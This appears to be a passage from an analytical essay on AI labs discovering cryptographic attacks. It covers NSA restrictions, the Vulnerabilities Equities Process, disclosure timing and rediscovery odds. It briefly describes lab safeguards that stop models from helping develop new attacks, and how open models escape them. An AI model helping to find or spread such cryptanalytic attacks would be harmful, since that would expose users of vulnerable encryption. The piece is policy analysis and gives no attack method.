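Early briefings can also leak easily, as happened with the lattice papers. Charles Hoskinson posted a hash of the main paper's title so he could later prove he had known it, but Aaronson writes that Michael DeBono used two AI models, Gemini and Fable, to guess the wording. From the title alone, Aaronson could tell which lattice problems the attack affected and roughly how fast it was. Anthropic published later that day, so the leak did no harm. If the title of the December work leaked, it could save an attacker months.

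### Restrictions inside the labs

Anthropic and OpenAI have limited who can see the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are also adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks. These safeguards make sense because hiding the method achieves little if a customer can ask the same model to find it again.

But it is hard to design a safeguard that blocks criminals without also blocking academic researchers. Safeguards kept two commercial models out of Fluri and colleagues' benchmark, but not the freely downloadable GLM-5.2. As open models improve, safeguards on commercial models will do less to stop attackers but will still hinder researchers who follow the rules.

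OpenAI has gone further by restricting the research itself. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* describes Mark Chen's instruction to staff. In passages that int08h quotes, Chen warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet" and named four fields: factoring, discrete logarithms, lattice problems and Boolean satisfiability, the family of puzzles that includes 3-SAT.

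The best argument for this instruction is that nobody can unlearn an attack. A company that never finds one can't have it stolen and never has to decide whom to tell. The instruction's weak point is that it includes lattice problems. ML-KEM and ML-DSA depend on them, and governments are telling everyone to adopt those schemes as fast as possible. If the schemes have a serious flaw, finding it now would be far cheaper than finding it after banks and browsers have finished switching.

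### What the NSA has asked for

The most detailed account of the government's plans is a Reuters report, carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). It relies on two unnamed people, who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. According to one of them, Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's had nearly stopped in November.

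The sources also described three rules that the agency was considering:

- People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant findings.
- AI companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

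*NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the agency disputed accounts that it had asked for a pause. In a statement quoted by Tangermann, the NSA denied "slowing down advances in technology" and said it was working with the labs on defence and on research that helps national security. That statement does not rule out a pause in one narrow field. The government probably did ask for one, since Reuters, *The New York Times* and Axios all reported that it had.

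Theft is the strongest reason for a pause. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the labs' work and use it to break encryption, and the labs are responsible for their own security. He argues that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to handle an unexpected encryption crisis. On a podcast, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the government's role, calling code-breaking research a "huge national security issue".

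The US government often requires security clearances for secret contract work but has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. If it required them for this research, the many foreign experts at AI companies might need exemptions or have to leave the work to Americans. One of Reuters' sources said that some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own results if the government classified them.

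Earlier attempts to control cryptography went badly. int08h recalls that in the 1980s the NSA wanted a standing committee to review academic papers before publication. In the 1990s the government treated strong encryption software as a munition. Phil Karn, an engineer, found that he could export a book of encryption code but needed a licence to export the same code on a floppy disk. Daniel Bernstein challenged the export rules in court, and in 1999 a panel of appeal judges ruled that they violated free speech. The court withdrew that ruling to hear the case again, but the government relaxed the rules in 2000, before the court could decide.

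The new proposals might be easier to enforce, because only a few companies now have the models and computers for the most advanced searches, whereas anyone could copy encryption software in the 1990s. But that applies only to American companies. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign labs would do the research Americans could not, and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Industry figures and other independent experts also think the controls would harm national security (Geller, 2026, *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*).

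### An agency that makes and breaks codes

The NSA protects the government's secrets and spies on other countries' communications. A new attack on a widely used cipher could expose those secrets but also help the agency spy, so the agency has reasons both to reveal the attack and to keep it secret.

The US government handles this conflict through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The White House published the current rules in November 2017. An agency that learns of a new flaw the public doesn't know about submits it to a secretariat, along with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it. Other agencies have five working days to say whether the flaw affects their work. If they can't agree, a board decides by majority vote. Its members come from ten departments and agencies, including the CIA and the Defense Department as well as the Treasury, Homeland Security and the Commerce Department,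 which NIST belongs to.

The board considers how many people use the product, how easily others could find the flaw, whether anyone can fix it, and how useful it is for intelligence or police work. It has to reconsider every year each flaw it keeps secret.

The NSA runs the secretariat. The rules also require anyone in government who finds a flaw in an NSA-approved cryptographic function to report it to the agency, which then submits it to the process. So the agency that may most want to keep a cryptographic attack secret also prepares the case that the other agencies consider. A heading in Soghoian's blog post describes the process as having tilted scales.

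The NSA has a mixed record of disclosing the flaws it finds. It used a flaw in Windows for more than five years, and told Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen its attack tool. In May 2017 other attackers used the stolen tool to spread the WannaCry program, which disrupted British hospitals. In January 2020, however, the agency told Microsoft about a flaw in how Windows checked elliptic-curve certificates, which could have let attackers forge signatures on software.

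The 2017 rules let the government keep a flaw secret, publish it in full, or tell people how to protect themselves without describing it. The government did something close to the last of these in December. That warning is some evidence that it is putting defence ahead of intelligence gathering in this case, because every target that stops using P-256 becomes harder for the NSA to read. But no agency appears to have said whether the December weaknesses went through the process.

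The process also covers only what the government does with its own knowledge, so it doesn't stop a private company from publishing an attack its model has found. Clearances could change that, because people who accept them can face prosecution for revealing classified information. If the first-look rule took effect, the NSA would learn of each important attack before most of the people who need to defend against it.

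### Delaying publication or slowing research

Goldwasser accepts that some results should stay private for a time, so that people can assess a dangerous discovery and prepare a defence. She also welcomes closer coordination between AI labs, security agencies and academic cryptographers. But she objects to slowing the research itself. She argues that modern cryptography is strong because experts have spent decades openly attacking it, and that adversaries will keep looking for weaknesses even if American labs stop.

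She co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells tools for computing on encrypted data, so she has a business interest in public confidence in cryptography. But the argument doesn't depend on her reputation. If labs stop looking, people outside a few intelligence agencies may never learn whether a better version of the attack works against P-384, one of the NSA's recommended stopgaps.

Anthropic and OpenAI cite Goldwasser's argument in the statement announcing their new safeguards. The argument and the safeguards are compatible if the companies keep testing cryptography internally and restrict only who can see the results. They are harder to reconcile with the reported pause.

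One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause, and that some estimates put China's models only 90 days behind America's. This comparison probably overstates the damage. The 90 days refer to models' general abilities, which can keep improving while one line of research is paused. A lab that resumes the research later may also have a better model for it. Defenders' lost time is harder to recover, because they are choosing replacements now.

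### How long secrecy could last

An earlier attack stayed secret for much longer. In 1974 the IBM team designing the cipher DES discovered differential cryptanalysis, which compares the encryptions of related messages, and kept it secret after discussions with the NSA. Sixteen years later, in 1990, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the same technique.

OpenAI reproduced Anthropic's elliptic-curve finding in about a month, possibly after hearing that there was something to find. That hint has been public since 2 December, and the NSA's list of algorithms to look for suggests where to start.

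But rivals may have weaker models. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives a longer lag for freely downloadable models than the 90 days Reuters' source mentioned for Chinese ones. Anthropic and OpenAI also used unreleased models, which may have been a few months ahead of anything public. If they were three months ahead, rivals three to seven months behind the best public models would catch up six to ten months after the discovery, or between April and August 2027 counting from the start of October.

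A rival that catches up might not find the attack, and a persistent team with a weaker model might find it sooner. The table therefore uses a fixed monthly chance that some rival finds it, and shows how likely the method is to remain exclusive, counting from early December.

| Chance of rediscovery each month | Chrome's deadline, March 2027 | Labs' own migration, June 2027 | US and UK deadlines, end of 2030 |
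|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 91% | 81% | 22% |
| 10% | 73% | 48% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 34% | 8% | Almost zero |

Withholding the method for a few months seems reasonable, because it gives browser makers a fair chance to remove the most dangerous keys first. It can't protect organisations that wait until 2030 unless rivals are remarkably slow to find the same attack. Those organisations also can't wait for a sign that others know the method, because a foreign intelligence agency that found the attack would have no reason to announce it.

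### What the public could learn in the meantime

Officials can keep the method secret and still disclose how serious the attack is. Soghoian wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak, and wants NIST, not the NSA, to explain the problem to the public. As he understands it, the experts who know the details have promised secrecy and risk losing access if they talk, so everyone else has to rely on partial accounts from people who may or may not have inside information. He fears the resulting panic will lead to rushed upgrades that break important systems, and cites the recent failure at the US aviation regulator as an example of the damage network changes can cause.

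There is a good case for his proposal, because NIST sets the civilian standards and many cryptographers distrust the NSA. But NIST published Dual EC, and the law still requires it to consult the NSA. In 2014 an outside panel told NIST to hire more cryptographers so that it could reject the NSA's advice when necessary. Britain's NCSC, which is part of the eavesdropping agency GCHQ, has also been more open than NIST in this case.

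Briefing more people makes leaks more likely, as Hoskinson's hash showed. CIRG's work on the lattice papers suggests that a small panel could limit this risk by studying the December attack in private and publishing only which curves it affects and roughly how much computation it needs. Organisations could then decide how quickly to move, and owners of RSA keys would know whether to worry.

People who don't trust a panel could ask for a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a claim is true without revealing why. Goldwasser helped invent the idea in the 1980s. Babbush and colleagues used one in 2026 to support their estimate of what a quantum computer would need to break bitcoin's elliptic curve, so readers could check the claim without seeing the design. The labs could try something similar, or break a smaller curve in public. Either would confirm to rivals that the attack works, but the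 two companies and the US government have already told them it exists.
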